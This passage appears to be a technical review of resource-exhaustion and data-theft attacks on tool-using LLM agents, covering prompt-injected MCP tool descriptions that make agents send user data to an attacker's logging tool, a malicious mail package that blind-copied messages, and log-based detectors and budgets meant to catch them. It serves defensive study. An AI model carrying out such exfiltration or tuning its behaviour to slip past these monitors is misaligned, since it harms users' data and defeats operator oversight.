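If an agent makes four tool calls and then answers, it calls the model five times. With a 1,000-token prompt and 200-token tool replies, the model reads 5,000 + 10 × 200 = 7,000 tokens in total, because it rereads all earlier replies on each call. If a malicious tool returns 2,000 tokens each time, the total rises to 25,000, more than three and a half times as much, with the same number of tool calls.

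The researchers tested this with two real providers, holding both turns and tool calls at four and comparing the attack with harmless sessions that did the same kind of work. After discounts for cached text (input the provider has recently processed and charges less for), the attacked sessions cost 1.25 times as much on one provider and 1.31 times as much on the other. The test included only five sessions of each kind per provider. Two related patterns under the same constraint cost between 0.88 and 1.24 times as much as the harmless sessions.

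So an attack can raise the bill without adding a call, but in this experiment the increase was small. The large losses came when sessions could also get longer. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, the amount of repeated input rose with the number of turns (correlation 0.79) and the number of tool calls (0.81).

Zhang and colleagues had prices for 69 attacked and nine harmless sessions. The harmless sessions cost a median of $0.014 and at most $0.025, while the attacked ones cost a median of $0.715 and at most $3.40. An alert at $0.10 would have flagged 51 of the 69 attacks, a recall of 74%, and none of the harmless sessions. It would have flagged only 5 of 14 sessions attacked with a variant that adjusts its replies as the session goes on. Nine harmless sessions are also too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

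The paper's most striking number, an increase of 14,293 times, is the ratio of all the input in a session to the input to the first model call. The attacks started from a trigger of only 2 to 10 tokens, so this ratio is large for any session that continues. A harmless session with GPT-4o reached 209 on the same measure.

Dong, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Clawdrain*, found something similar in a deployment with real billing. They installed a malicious add-on in their own copy of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and ran it with three commercial models. The cost of a request rose by a factor of between 2.75 and 14.79. In the two successful sessions for which they report call counts, the agent made only two and six extra tool calls and took about 24 and 56 seconds longer than normal.

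Long output was not the main cause of the extra token use. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro session that used the most tokens, input rose from 13,337 to 218,697 tokens while output rose from 267 to 1,273. Gemini and DeepSeek kept their output short by writing scripts to do the repetitive work that the add-on demanded. In the simulator that Zhou and colleagues used, models wrote more than 57,000 tokens per question. The set-ups differ in several ways, but an agent with general-purpose tools may well avoid some of the token use that a simulator predicts.

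The dollar increases are upper bounds because Dong and colleagues applied list prices to all the tokens. About 91% of the input in that Gemini session was cached, and providers usually charge less for cached text. The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. Gemini's token use rose 16.4-fold compared with an ordinary request, but 8.9-fold compared with a matched run.

The most expensive session, run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $1.01 instead of $0.19 and did not return the expected result. An operator who monitors only completed tasks could miss it.

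### Token and cost budgets beside a call limit

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of limit that the operator's software checks before each new model call. Their middle settings were:

- Tokens: at most 20,000 in one turn and 50,000 in a session.
- Growth: a stop if the input grows by more than 10,000 tokens between two model calls, or by more than three times the first input, provided that the growth is over 2,000 tokens.
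- Calls: at most five tool-using turns in a row, three calls in one turn and 15 calls in total.
- Cost: a stop once the session has cost more than $0.10.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against these limits, and all 41 ended early. In a later replay with a revised call limit, the growth rule reacted first in 40 cases and the token limit in one, so the call limit was never first. However, the researchers designed these attacks themselves, and most of them make the input grow quickly. They also built seven test sequences to exercise all four limits, including four for the call limit in which the input grows too slowly to trigger the growth rule. A call limit is still useful against a long series of small replies.

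A limit of five tool-using turns in a row interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows in one test, each of which needed 8 to 12 steps. A revised version enforces the limit only if the input is also growing abnormally, and it interrupted none of the 60. The cost limit still stopped seven of them.

The growth rule raised two false alarms in 1,050 harmless sessions. A simple ceiling of 20,000 tokens raised none but reacted later. About 26% of an attack's cost had accrued by the time the ceiling stopped it, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth rule. An operator who can't tune a growth rule would still get most of the benefit from the ceiling.

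Like call limits, cost budgets can interrupt long, legitimate work. With a fixed budget of $0.10, an agent completed 13 of 24 legitimate workflows, and the budget interrupted nine. The researchers then tried a budget that started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 and $0.16 as the agent reached certain milestones. Software outside the agent confirmed the milestones, so the agent couldn't raise its own budget by claiming progress. With this budget, the agent completed 22 workflows and none were interrupted by the budget, at a mean cost of $0.113 per session instead of $0.099.

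That comparison used one model, and caching may explain part of the difference. Under the fixed budget, 4 of 12 workflows finished when that condition was run first, but 9 of 12 finished when it was run second and the provider could reuse cached text. An agent can therefore exceed a dollar budget in one run and stay within it in another while doing the same work. Logging tokens and price separately is safer for detection.

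An operator can also make each call cheaper without changing the number of calls. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that kept every tool reply in full with agents whose software deleted old replies or replaced them with short summaries of the facts. Keeping everything raised the mean cost by 21% to 36% on tasks where the replies were mostly repetitive. On tasks that needed the earlier replies, agents with summaries completed 10 of 12 on one provider and 11 of 12 on the other, while agents whose software deleted the replies completed only 2 of 12 on each.

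### The attacks compared

| Attack | Change in tool calls | Change in tokens per call | Change in total cost | Limit that would react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long exchange with a malicious server (Zhou and colleagues) | Probably 1 to 6 | Output up about 11 to 110 times | Output tokens up 66 to 658 times | Token budget; a call limit only if it is below six |
| Repeated status checks (Yu and colleagues) | 5 to 200 on the chat task | Little change in shorter tests | Tokens up 8.7 times in shorter tests; no billed cost measured | Call limit, or a limit on the status tool |
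| Oversized replies, calls held at four (Zhang and colleagues) | None | More input per model call | Up 1.25 to 1.31 times | No call limit; a cost budget only if it is very close to the normal cost |
| Oversized replies, session free to continue (Zhang and colleagues) | More calls in the costlier attacks | More input per model call | Median of $0.715, against $0.014 for harmless sessions | Growth rule first, then a token or cost budget |
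| Malicious OpenClaw add-on (Dong and colleagues) | 2 to 6 extra | Mostly more input to reread | Up 2.75 to 14.79 times at list prices | Token or cost budget; a call limit only if it is very tight |

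## Data theft that adds one tool call or none

An attacker who wants to steal data needs far fewer tool calls than one who wants to run up a bill. A single call can send the attacker a whole conversation. If the attacker controls a tool the agent already uses, the theft needs no extra call.

### One call after the work is done

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that adds one tool call. The attacker runs an MCP server that the user has enabled alongside the servers that do the real work. One of its tool descriptions contains a prompt injection, so the agent finishes the user's job, calls a logging tool on the attacker's server, and then replies. The extra call is meant to carry the user's request, the name of the server that handled the last legitimate call, what that server returned, and the reply the agent is about to give.

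The researchers tested four models on 555 tasks with five MCP servers: GitHub, the map service Mapbox, PayPal, a source of Yahoo Finance data, and Playwright, which controls a web browser. They used five metrics:

- how often the agent made the extra call after its last legitimate one
- how accurately that call reproduced the four items
- the change in how many of the user's tasks the agent completed
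- the change in how often legitimate calls to the attacker's server succeeded
- the change in token use

GPT-5 never produced a valid tool call on two of the servers, which left 18 combinations of model and server. In those, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of sessions, and in 15 of the 18 the rate was at least 80%. When it made the call, 77% to 96% of the items were accurate. The GitHub results show how much the side effects varied:

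| Model | Sessions with the extra call | Tasks completed, without and with the attack | Tokens, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 74.9%, 74.9% | 23,900, 32,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 71.9%, 78.5% | 49,500, 76,000 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 72.1%, 50.6% | 27,600, 24,700 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 63.5%, 62.5% | 22,600, 30,700 |

In 16 of the 18 combinations, task completion changed by less than seven percentage points. In the other two, both with GPT-5, it fell by 21.5 points on GitHub and 18.4 points on Mapbox. An operator who tracks completed tasks might notice a drop that large if the attack reached many sessions, but would have no reason to look at the other 16 combinations.

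Token use is not much better as a signal. Under attack, it less than doubled in every combination and fell in five. The resource amplification attacks that Zhou and colleagues measured raised output at least 66-fold, which a token budget can easily detect. In the data theft tests, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged fewer tokens on PayPal tasks under attack (37,500) than on GitHub tasks without an attack (49,500).

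The attack also worked in two commercial products, the Cursor code editor and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, each tested in one configuration. The user gets much the same answer, but Hu and colleagues note that their metrics don't show whether the user would notice the extra call on screen.

### How the defences did

The researchers tested several defences on GitHub tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Without a defence, the agent made the extra call in 62.6% of sessions.

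| Type of defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level | Adds protective wording to the agent's prompt | Extra call in 59.6% of sessions |
| Audit by a language model | GPT-4o reviews tool descriptions before use | Extra call in 55.4% of sessions |
| Dependency graph | Checks calls against a plan of which tools depend on which | Extra call in 60.5% of sessions |
| Injection detector, DataSentinel | Classifies tool descriptions | Flagged none of 100 malicious descriptions |
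| Injection detector, second method | Looks for instructions in tool descriptions | Flagged 91 of 100 malicious and 136 of 159 harmless descriptions |

The last detector catches many malicious descriptions, but it flags harmless ones at nearly the same rate. If one description in a hundred were malicious, only about 1.1% of its flags would be correct, barely better than picking descriptions at random. Hu and colleagues explain that ordinary tool descriptions often tell an agent when and how to call a tool, so instruction-like wording doesn't reliably distinguish malicious descriptions from harmless ones.

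They recommend checking the action as well as the text that led to it. The operator's software could require separate approval when a call sends one server's data to another, or when the task doesn't need the call. They did not test these controls.

### Setting a limit to catch one extra call

Suppose a task normally takes five calls and the theft adds a sixth. A hard limit of five blocks the theft, but a limit of six allows it. The operator therefore has to know exactly how many calls the task needs before the agent starts, and set the limit to that number. Even then, if the agent finds what it needs in four calls, the attacker's call is the fifth and the limit allows it.

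Honest sessions can also need a sixth call. If the third call times out and the agent repeats it, the limit would block the last step, which is often the one the user wanted, such as posting a comment after reading the discussion.

The trade-off can be written exactly. Let N be the number of calls a session would make without the attack, so the attacked version makes N + 1. An alert above L calls fires on a harmless session if N is greater than L, and on an attacked one if N is at least L. If the attack hits sessions at random:

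recall − false-positive rate = share of sessions in which N = L

In the invented record of 1,000 support sessions, 620 took exactly three calls. An alert above three calls would flag every session in which an attack added one call, but also 38% of the harmless ones, or about 1,900 a day if the agent handles 5,000. Raising the alert to the 99th percentile, above 12 calls, would cut the false-positive rate to 1%. But at most 2% of the sessions took exactly 12 calls, so the alert would flag at most 3% of the attacked sessions.

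A separate limit for each tool works better than one limit on all calls. If the operator allows zero calls to every tool the job doesn't use, the software refuses the logging call no matter how many calls came before it. But a limit of zero is really a permission rule, because it blocks calls by the tool's name rather than by counting them.

### A mail tool that copied every message

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that a package called postmark-mcp was sending its author copies of users' outgoing e-mail. Postmark is a service that companies use to send receipts, password resets and other automatic mail. Postmark's owner had put an MCP server on GitHub. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), another developer copied the code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Fifteen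 versions worked normally before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an outside address in the blind-copy (BCC) field of each message.

Postmark confirmed the impersonation and the hidden copies, and denied any involvement. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives the same version and method and credits Google's open-source security team.

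It's much less clear how much mail the author received. Koi guessed 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gives about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 messages a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total, and dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The two download figures are compatible if the package was online for little more than a week. Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of users, because one organisation can download a package many times.

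The agent's own log would probably have looked normal. According to Postmark's documentation for the genuine server, the agent sends a message by supplying a recipient, a subject, the text, and optionally a sender and a tag. The result confirms that the message was sent and gives its identifier, recipient and subject. Neither the call nor the result has a BCC field. The fake server was a copy with one line added, so its log entries should have had the same form.

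Each e-mail therefore took one call to the right tool, with the recipient the user wanted. The theft happened inside the tool after the agent called it. Even a limit of one call per session would have let through one e-mail and its copy.

### Records that could reveal the theft

| Record | Log-To-Leak | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | One more than the task needs | Normal |
| Tool names | A logging tool the task does not need | Normal |
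| Arguments | The user's request and another server's data | Normal |
| Network log | A connection to the attacker's server | Probably only the usual connection to Postmark |
| Mail provider's log | Nothing | An extra recipient |

For Log-To-Leak, the tool's name may be enough to reveal the theft if the agent has a narrow job. The name is weaker evidence in a company whose agents routinely save records with a genuine logging tool. The operator then has to check which server received the call and whether anyone approved that server to hold other services' data.

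For postmark-mcp, the best evidence was in the mail provider's records. Postmark's Messages API lets a customer retrieve the BCC field and the full list of recipients for each message. The agent's log has the message identifier, so software can match the two records and flag any message with a recipient who isn't in the agent's tool call. A customer that deliberately copies all its mail to an archive can exempt that address.

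Counting messages at the provider wouldn't have helped, because Postmark counts an e-mail with several recipients as one message. Its records also expire after 45 days by default (customers can choose from 7 to 365 days), so an operator who learns of a bad package two months late may have no records left to compare.

The match works only because the copies went through the victim's own mail account. As *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out, anyone who installs such a package runs its code with their full user permissions. Malicious code could therefore send data directly elsewhere, and only that machine's network log would record the connection. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the operator has no such log.

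Koi found the package when its scanner flagged a code change in the new version. Operators can store each tool server's version number with every call. Many users install the latest version automatically, so without that number it's hard to work out which messages the agent sent after the malicious update.

### What network logs add

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, used network traffic to decide whether an attack had succeeded. They asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions, and recorded every request that reached a server they controlled. In 480 runs, the agent leaked data about 89% of the time. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, since the answer could still be a good summary.

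Those rates come from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with the secret placed directly in its input, so they probably overstate the risk for a stronger model in a careful deployment. The advantage of the network log depends less on the model, because the log contains the destination of each request whether or not the agent mentions the request to the user.

Lan and colleagues found that network controls, such as a list of permitted domains, were considerably more effective than protective wording in the prompt. Such a list suits an agent that should contact only a few known services, but it would have done less in the other two cases. In Log-To-Leak, the user had enabled the attacker's server, so its domain could well be on the list. The fake mail tool needed access to Postmark to work, so the list would have had to permit Postmark.

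### Legitimate agents also send data out

Log-To-Leak does produce a recognisable sequence of calls, in which the agent reads private data and then sends it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that such theft is possible when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. For an agent with all three, a log rule can flag each session in which the agent reads data and then sends data out.

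Useful agents do this routinely, so the rule would flag, for example, every normal session of the support agent. Similarly, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that a rule that fires whenever an agent reads a web page and then writes a report also fires on ordinary research.

More context can separate the two, such as where the destination came from and how much data the recipient needs. A reply to the address on the ticket is expected, but a message to an address that appeared only in a web page needs an explanation. A customer who asks about a delivery needs the order's status, but not the internal notes on their account. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes software that follows data from the tools that retrieve it to the tools that transmit it. The software excludes data the user meant to share and data the receiving tool needs to work, and treats the rest as possible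 over-exposure.

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a program that audits full logs for connections between reads and sends. It checks whether material from an outside source reappears in a later call, even in different words. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. It can also track data that the agent stores in one session and uses in another days later, which a rule applied to single sessions would miss.

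NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5% on 400 scenarios that the researchers built themselves. These figures measure whether it found a real flow of information, not whether the flow was harmful. It also works after the fact, so it can help an investigator but can't stop the call. It would have had little evidence to analyze in the postmark-mcp case, because the extra recipient never appeared in the agent's log.

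Cai and colleagues rely on the user to confirm whether a flagged flow is harmful. If an agent sends a month's invoices to an outside address, a reviewer may need to know whether the company's accountant uses that address, and the tool-use log may not contain the answer.

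## Two detectors trained on tool-call logs

A person can write log rules for attack patterns they choose in advance, such as too many calls or a read followed by a send. Software can also learn what to flag from stored sessions. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns from normal sessions which calls to expect and in what order, and flags sessions that depart from that pattern. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trains a detector on both attacked and harmless sessions, and measures how much worse detection gets when the log contains no text.

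### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each session a score and flag the session if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall, the share of attacked sessions that are flagged, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that are flagged.

Researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every attacked session above every harmless one has an AUROC of 1.

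A detector can use the call count itself as its score. Suppose four harmless sessions had 3, 3, 5 and 12 calls, and three attacked sessions had 4, 8 and 42. An alert above six calls flags two of the three attacked sessions and one of the four harmless ones, so recall is 67% and the false-positive rate is 25%. An alert above three calls raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 50%. The AUROC here is the share of the 12 possible pairs of attacked and harmless sessions in which the attacked session has more calls. The session with 42 calls has more than all four harmless sessions, the one with 8 has more than three, and the one with 4 has more than two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75.

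An operator can't determine from AUROC which threshold to use or what share of the alerts will be real. That share also depends on how rare attacks are.

### How TraceAegis learns the normal order

TraceAegis needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. It uses the log of a gateway, which is software that all tool calls pass through, and takes from it each tool's input, its output and the order of the calls. From a collection of normal sessions, it builds a profile of one agent in four steps:

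1. It assigns each tool a level, starting from the tool's earliest position in any normal session. It then adjusts the levels until they fit all the sessions together. Two tools that appear in either order end up on the same level.
2. It cuts each session into "execution units", which contain one tool from each level. A clinic agent might analyse a patient's symptoms and then fetch the visit checklists for orthopaedics and psychiatry. That session gives two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry.
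3. A language model turns each unit into a rule. If the patient reported knee pain and the agent suggested orthopaedics, the rule is that knee pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. The language model merges rules from units with the same sequence of tools. A second session with arm pain widens the rule to "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

To check a new session, TraceAegis cuts it into units in the same way and looks for each unit in the profile. If the order of calls doesn't fit, TraceAegis flags the session. Otherwise, a language model compares the content of the calls with the rules. For example, an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department may have called its tools in a normal order, so only this comparison can reveal the mistake.

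### A refund before the look-up

Suppose the hypothetical support agent can also issue refunds. In its normal refund sessions, it reads the ticket, looks up the order, checks the delivery and the payment in either order, and then issues the refund. TraceAegis would sort the tools like this:

| Level | Tools |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read ticket |
| 2 | Look up order |
| 3 | Check delivery, check payment |
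| 4 | Issue refund |

If the agent reads a ticket and issues the refund before looking up the order and making the two checks, the levels run 1, 4, 2, 3, 3. Levels never fall in a normal session, so the drop from 4 to 2 marks this one as abnormal. A session in which the agent checks the payment before the delivery has levels 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and passes.

The normal and abnormal sessions each have five calls and use the same five tools, so neither a call limit nor a list of permitted tools would flag the abnormal one. The tool names and their order are enough to tell the sessions apart, so the log doesn't need to contain any text.

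Liu and colleagues describe TraceAegis as a way to analyse finished runs, so in this example the money would already be gone. An operator could check each call against the same sequence before it runs, because the refund is out of place as soon as the agent requests it. If the agent made all the checks first and then refunded an ineligible purchase, the sequence would be normal, and detection would depend on the content of the calls.

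### Results for a clinic and a purchasing department

Liu and colleagues built two agents for their benchmark. The clinic agent recommends departments and fetches checklists from 18 of them, and the purchasing agent routes a company's requests to the right division. Each agent has 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions have an unfamiliar sequence of tool calls, caused by an improper request or a malicious tool result. The other half have a familiar sequence with a mistake in the content, such as recommending psychiatry for back pain. Many of these mistakes could happen without an attacker.

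The results below are for TraceAegis with the language model DeepSeek-V3, and for DeepSeek-V3 judging the sessions without TraceAegis. Each row covers 150 sessions.

| Abnormal sessions | Average calls (normal average) | Flagged by DeepSeek-V3 alone | Flagged by TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, unfamiliar sequence | 3.41 (4.67) | 120 | 141 |
| Clinic, wrong content | 6.63 (4.67) | 113 | 148 |
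| Purchasing, unfamiliar sequence | 7.29 (9.00) | 143 | 150 |
| Purchasing, wrong content | 10.19 (9.00) | 84 | 130 |

Sessions with unfamiliar sequences were shorter than normal on average, so an alert for long sessions would probably miss most of them, though averages alone can't confirm this. Across both kinds of abnormal session, the clinic agent averaged 5.02 calls, compared with 4.67 in normal sessions, and the purchasing agent averaged 8.74, compared with 9.00. The number of calls was therefore a poor signal here, but TraceAegis flagged 96% of the clinic agent's abnormal sessions and 93% of the purchasing agent's.

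Liu and colleagues don't report false-positive rates, but their other figures imply about 3% for the clinic agent and 7% for the purchasing agent. At the lower rate, an operator with 5,000 harmless sessions a day would still get 150 or more false alarms.

The choice of language model mattered most for detecting mistakes in content. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis flagged all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of the five models tested. For wrong content, it flagged 130 cases with DeepSeek-V3 but only 64 with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model. This is probably because software can compare sequences exactly, but the model has to judge whether the content fits.

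The researchers also removed parts of TraceAegis to see what each contributed. With GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic agent, recall was 97% for the full version, 92% without the rules about content, and 58% without the levels. Recall fell so far without the levels partly because the language model then wrote rules from whole sessions, and one rule mixed up visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology.

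The 92% recall without the rules isn't a clean measure of what order alone can detect. Half of the abnormal sessions are supposed to follow familiar sequences, so a check of order alone should catch only about half of all abnormal sessions. Either the reduced version still used some of the content, or many of those sequences were less familiar than labeled.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, while an internal team attacked it. The agent normally collects context, prepares it, analyses code, verifies its findings at runtime and writes a report. In one attack, the agent wrote the report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis flagged the reversed order, which a count of calls could miss. It flagged 132 of 140 attacks on the sequence of calls, a recall of 94.3%, which the researchers call accuracy. They don't report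 the number of false alarms on the company's ordinary sessions.

### One profile for each agent

TraceAegis has to learn each agent separately. Rules learned from the clinic's agent don't work for the purchasing department's, and each profile in the benchmark needed many sessions known to be normal. Both agents also follow nearly fixed procedures, which is the best case for this kind of detector. A general assistant has no standard order of calls for it to learn, and no single normal call count.

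The profile also needs maintenance. By design, new sessions can add relationships between tools but can't remove old ones. If an attacked session gets into the training data, TraceAegis will accept its sequence until someone finds the session and rebuilds the profile without it. A procedure that the company has stopped using will also be accepted until someone removes it in the same way.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) give a better idea of what the order of tool calls adds in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They trained several detectors on *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of 12,536 artificial sessions written by a language model. One detector used the number of calls to each tool and ten general facts about the session, such as how varied the tools were, and had an AUROC of 0.879. Another used the same ten facts but read the tool names in sequence,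 and had an AUROC of 0.936. At thresholds meant to catch 80% of attacks, the sequence detector had a false-positive rate of 4.5%, compared with 19% for the count detector, but its recall was also lower (68% compared with 77%).

The sequence detector's advantage depended on familiar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names at test time, its AUROC fell to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose to 74%. A detector that used only the ten general facts stayed at an AUROC of 0.830. The sequence detector could therefore become the worse of the two when a company gives its agent a batch of new tools. Randomly hiding some tool names during training helped a lot, keeping the false-positive rate at 7% or below.

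### Sessions as graphs and text as numbers

Zavrak's main data come from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark with 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. He used 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacks changed the arguments of a tool call, falsified the tool's result, or did both.

His software turns each session into a graph, in which each point is a tool call. It links consecutive calls, and it also links two calls when part of one call's result reappears in the arguments of a later call. For example, if an agent reads a file and then e-mails a name from it, the second kind of link connects the reading and the mailing.

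Each call also needs a numerical description, and Zavrak compared two kinds. The metadata description contains the tool's name, the length of the result and a hash of the arguments. The hash lets the detector recognise arguments it has seen before but doesn't encode their meaning. The content description consists of a text embedding of the arguments and another of the result. A text embedding is a list of numbers, here 384, that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

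GraphSAGE, a type of neural network, then combines each call's description with those of the calls linked to it. It takes the average and the maximum of each number in the combined descriptions across the session, and a final layer uses these to classify the session as attacked or harmless.

Zavrak also gave the embeddings to simpler methods that ignore the links. One of these was XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees.

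| Method | Description of the calls | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Metadata | 0.640 | – | – |
| GraphSAGE | Content | 0.917 | 77% | 11% |
| Neural network without links | Content | 0.896 | 77% | 14% |
| Logistic regression | Content | 0.917 | 87% | 13% |
| Random forest | Content | 0.974 | 97% | 19% |
| XGBoost | Content | 0.975 | 93% | 7% |

The same GraphSAGE method scored 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. With metadata, the detector would rate a random harmless session as more suspicious than a random attacked one 36% of the time. The 0.640 is a rough figure because the metadata score varied a lot across Zavrak's three splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.106.

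The links between calls made little difference. Removing them lowered the AUROC from 0.917 to 0.896, and XGBoost did best without any links. Zavrak's links have no direction, so if an agent made the same calls in reverse, the links between neighbouring calls would be identical. His attacks also mostly alter text and leave the sequence of calls unchanged, so any detector would find little in the order. These results therefore don't contradict those for TraceAegis.

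### The hardest attack changes one argument

Recall depended heavily on what the attacker had changed. In one of Zavrak's test runs, GraphSAGE gave these results:

| What the attacker changed | Attacked sessions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and results | 527 | 0.869 |
| Results only | 77 | 0.818 |
| Arguments only | 57 | 0.368 |

GraphSAGE caught only about 21 of the 57 sessions with altered arguments. Zavrak explains that replacing a single value, such as a file path, changes the embedding only slightly, possibly within normal variation. The sample is small, but the explanation is plausible. It also suggests that embeddings would be poor at detecting the support agent's reply to a stranger, where the only clue is one e-mail address. A simple rule that compares the recipient with the address on the ticket would do better, because it checks for an exact match rather than similarity.

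About 82% of the attacks in RAS-Eval change both arguments and results, the kind that GraphSAGE detects best. Its overall recall in this test run was also about 82%, but it would be about 69% if the three kinds of attack were equally common. An operator who mainly worries about altered recipients or account numbers can expect lower recall than the overall figures suggest.

Zavrak got weaker results on ATBench, a set of 999 usable sessions with 2,084 different tools, where the best method reached an AUROC of 0.784. ATBench sessions typically have only two or three calls, and Zavrak describes the attacks as subtler, so each session contains less evidence.

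### When training and test sessions share tasks

Researchers usually split sessions at random into training and test sets. If several sessions come from the same task, they will probably appear in both sets. Zavrak measured the effect of this overlap with a graph attention network, which is closely related to GraphSAGE. The AUROC for metadata was 0.898 with a random split and 0.640 when he kept all the sessions of a task in the same set.

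His explanation is that the detector had learned which tools belong to which task. Suppose the training data contain 50 attacked sessions and two harmless ones for a task that sets an alarm. A detector can learn that use of the alarm tools usually indicates an attack. It will do well on other sessions of that task without having learned anything about attacks. The shortcut is useless or harmful when the task is new or an ordinary user wants to set an alarm.

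The score for content fell less under the stricter test, from 0.992 to 0.891. A reader who saw only the random division might have concluded that metadata (0.898) is nearly as good as content (0.992).

Abbasi and colleagues found no such drop on AgentDrift. A detector that used only the number of calls to each tool scored 0.777 when tasks overlapped and 0.788 when they didn't. This fits Zavrak's explanation well, because all the tasks in one AgentDrift domain, such as banking, share the same tools, so a detector can't identify the task from the tools.

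Like shared tasks, predictable injection timing can inflate scores. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) used AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. They predicted whether an agent had just read an injection from only seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard test. The AUROC fell to 0.65 to 0.75 when the researchers compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments, which real attackers have no reason to copy.

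Detectors that read content can rely on similar accidental patterns in the data. Abbasi and colleagues found five fixed attack phrases that appear in 99.6% of successful AgentDojo attacks and in no harmless session, so searching for those phrases detects these attacks almost perfectly. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training sessions, excluding those written to look suspicious, and in under 5% of the attacked ones. A text detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 on each dataset when trained on that dataset. It scored 0.520, close to guessing, when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo.

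Zavrak's content results could have the same kind of flaw. His harmless sessions come from eight language models, but all the attacked sessions come from one, GLM-4-Flash. A detector could score well by recognising how that model writes. Zavrak checked that metadata can't identify the model, but he had too few harmless sessions from GLM-4-Flash to rule out that text can. Content probably helps, since the attacks change it, but some of the difference between 0.640 and 0.917 may come from recognising the model.

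### The number of calls as a signal by itself

Zavrak's comparison doesn't show whether call counts work, because his metadata don't include the number of calls, and averages and maxima mostly don't reflect it. A session with three identical status checks has the same average and maximum as one with 200. His attacks also weren't designed to multiply calls, unlike the attacks that waste calls and tokens, so including the count might not have improved detection much.

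Abbasi and colleagues report that the number of calls alone separated successful attacks from harmless sessions on AgentDojo with an AUROC of 0.675. That is slightly above Zavrak's metadata score, though the data and the attacks differ. A detector with ten features, including the number of calls, repeated calls and the length of results, reached 0.741.

The researchers removed sessions with fewer than two calls before their main tests. This left 392 of the 628 harmless sessions and 2,294 of the 2,364 successful attacks. An alert on every session with at least two calls would therefore have had a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 62%. Attacked sessions are probably longer because the agent often does the attacker's task as well as the user's.

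There are several reasons not to rely on the 0.675. GPT-4o produced 81% of the successful attacks, while the harmless sessions came from a more even mix of five models, which may differ in how many calls they make. Gemini 2.0 Flash made fewer than two calls in 77 of its 132 harmless sessions. AgentDojo sessions are also short. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that they have only three to five calls, too few to model an agent's behaviour, and joins 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. The attacker's two extra calls are much harder to notice in a session of that length than in one of three calls.

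AgentDrift can't show whether the number of tool calls helps identify attacked sessions. It randomly assigned each session, harmless or attacked, a target length of three to eight calls, so length should be of little use in telling them apart.

The ten-feature detector also shows how unstable such signals can be. On AgentDrift, most of its ability to detect attacks in an unfamiliar domain came from the length of the tool results. An attacker who plants text in a result can change its length, and when Abbasi and colleagues changed that length, a related detector's recall dropped from 77% to 3%. On AgentDojo, the relationship between result length and attacks was reversed, and the ten-feature detector trained on AgentDrift scored 0.482, slightly worse than guessing.

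*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares types of attack within one collection of 4,047 sessions. Ten detectors used the application log, which contains the user's request, the tool descriptions and the agent's calls and messages. Some used counts and other numerical features, and others used the text. Their average AUROC was 0.915 for attacks that exhaust resources but only 0.586 for silent theft through a logging tool. This doesn't test counts alone, but it fits the measured attacks on cost and on data, because wasted work leaves many traces in an agent's log and a theft inside a tool may leave none.

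### What the stored text costs

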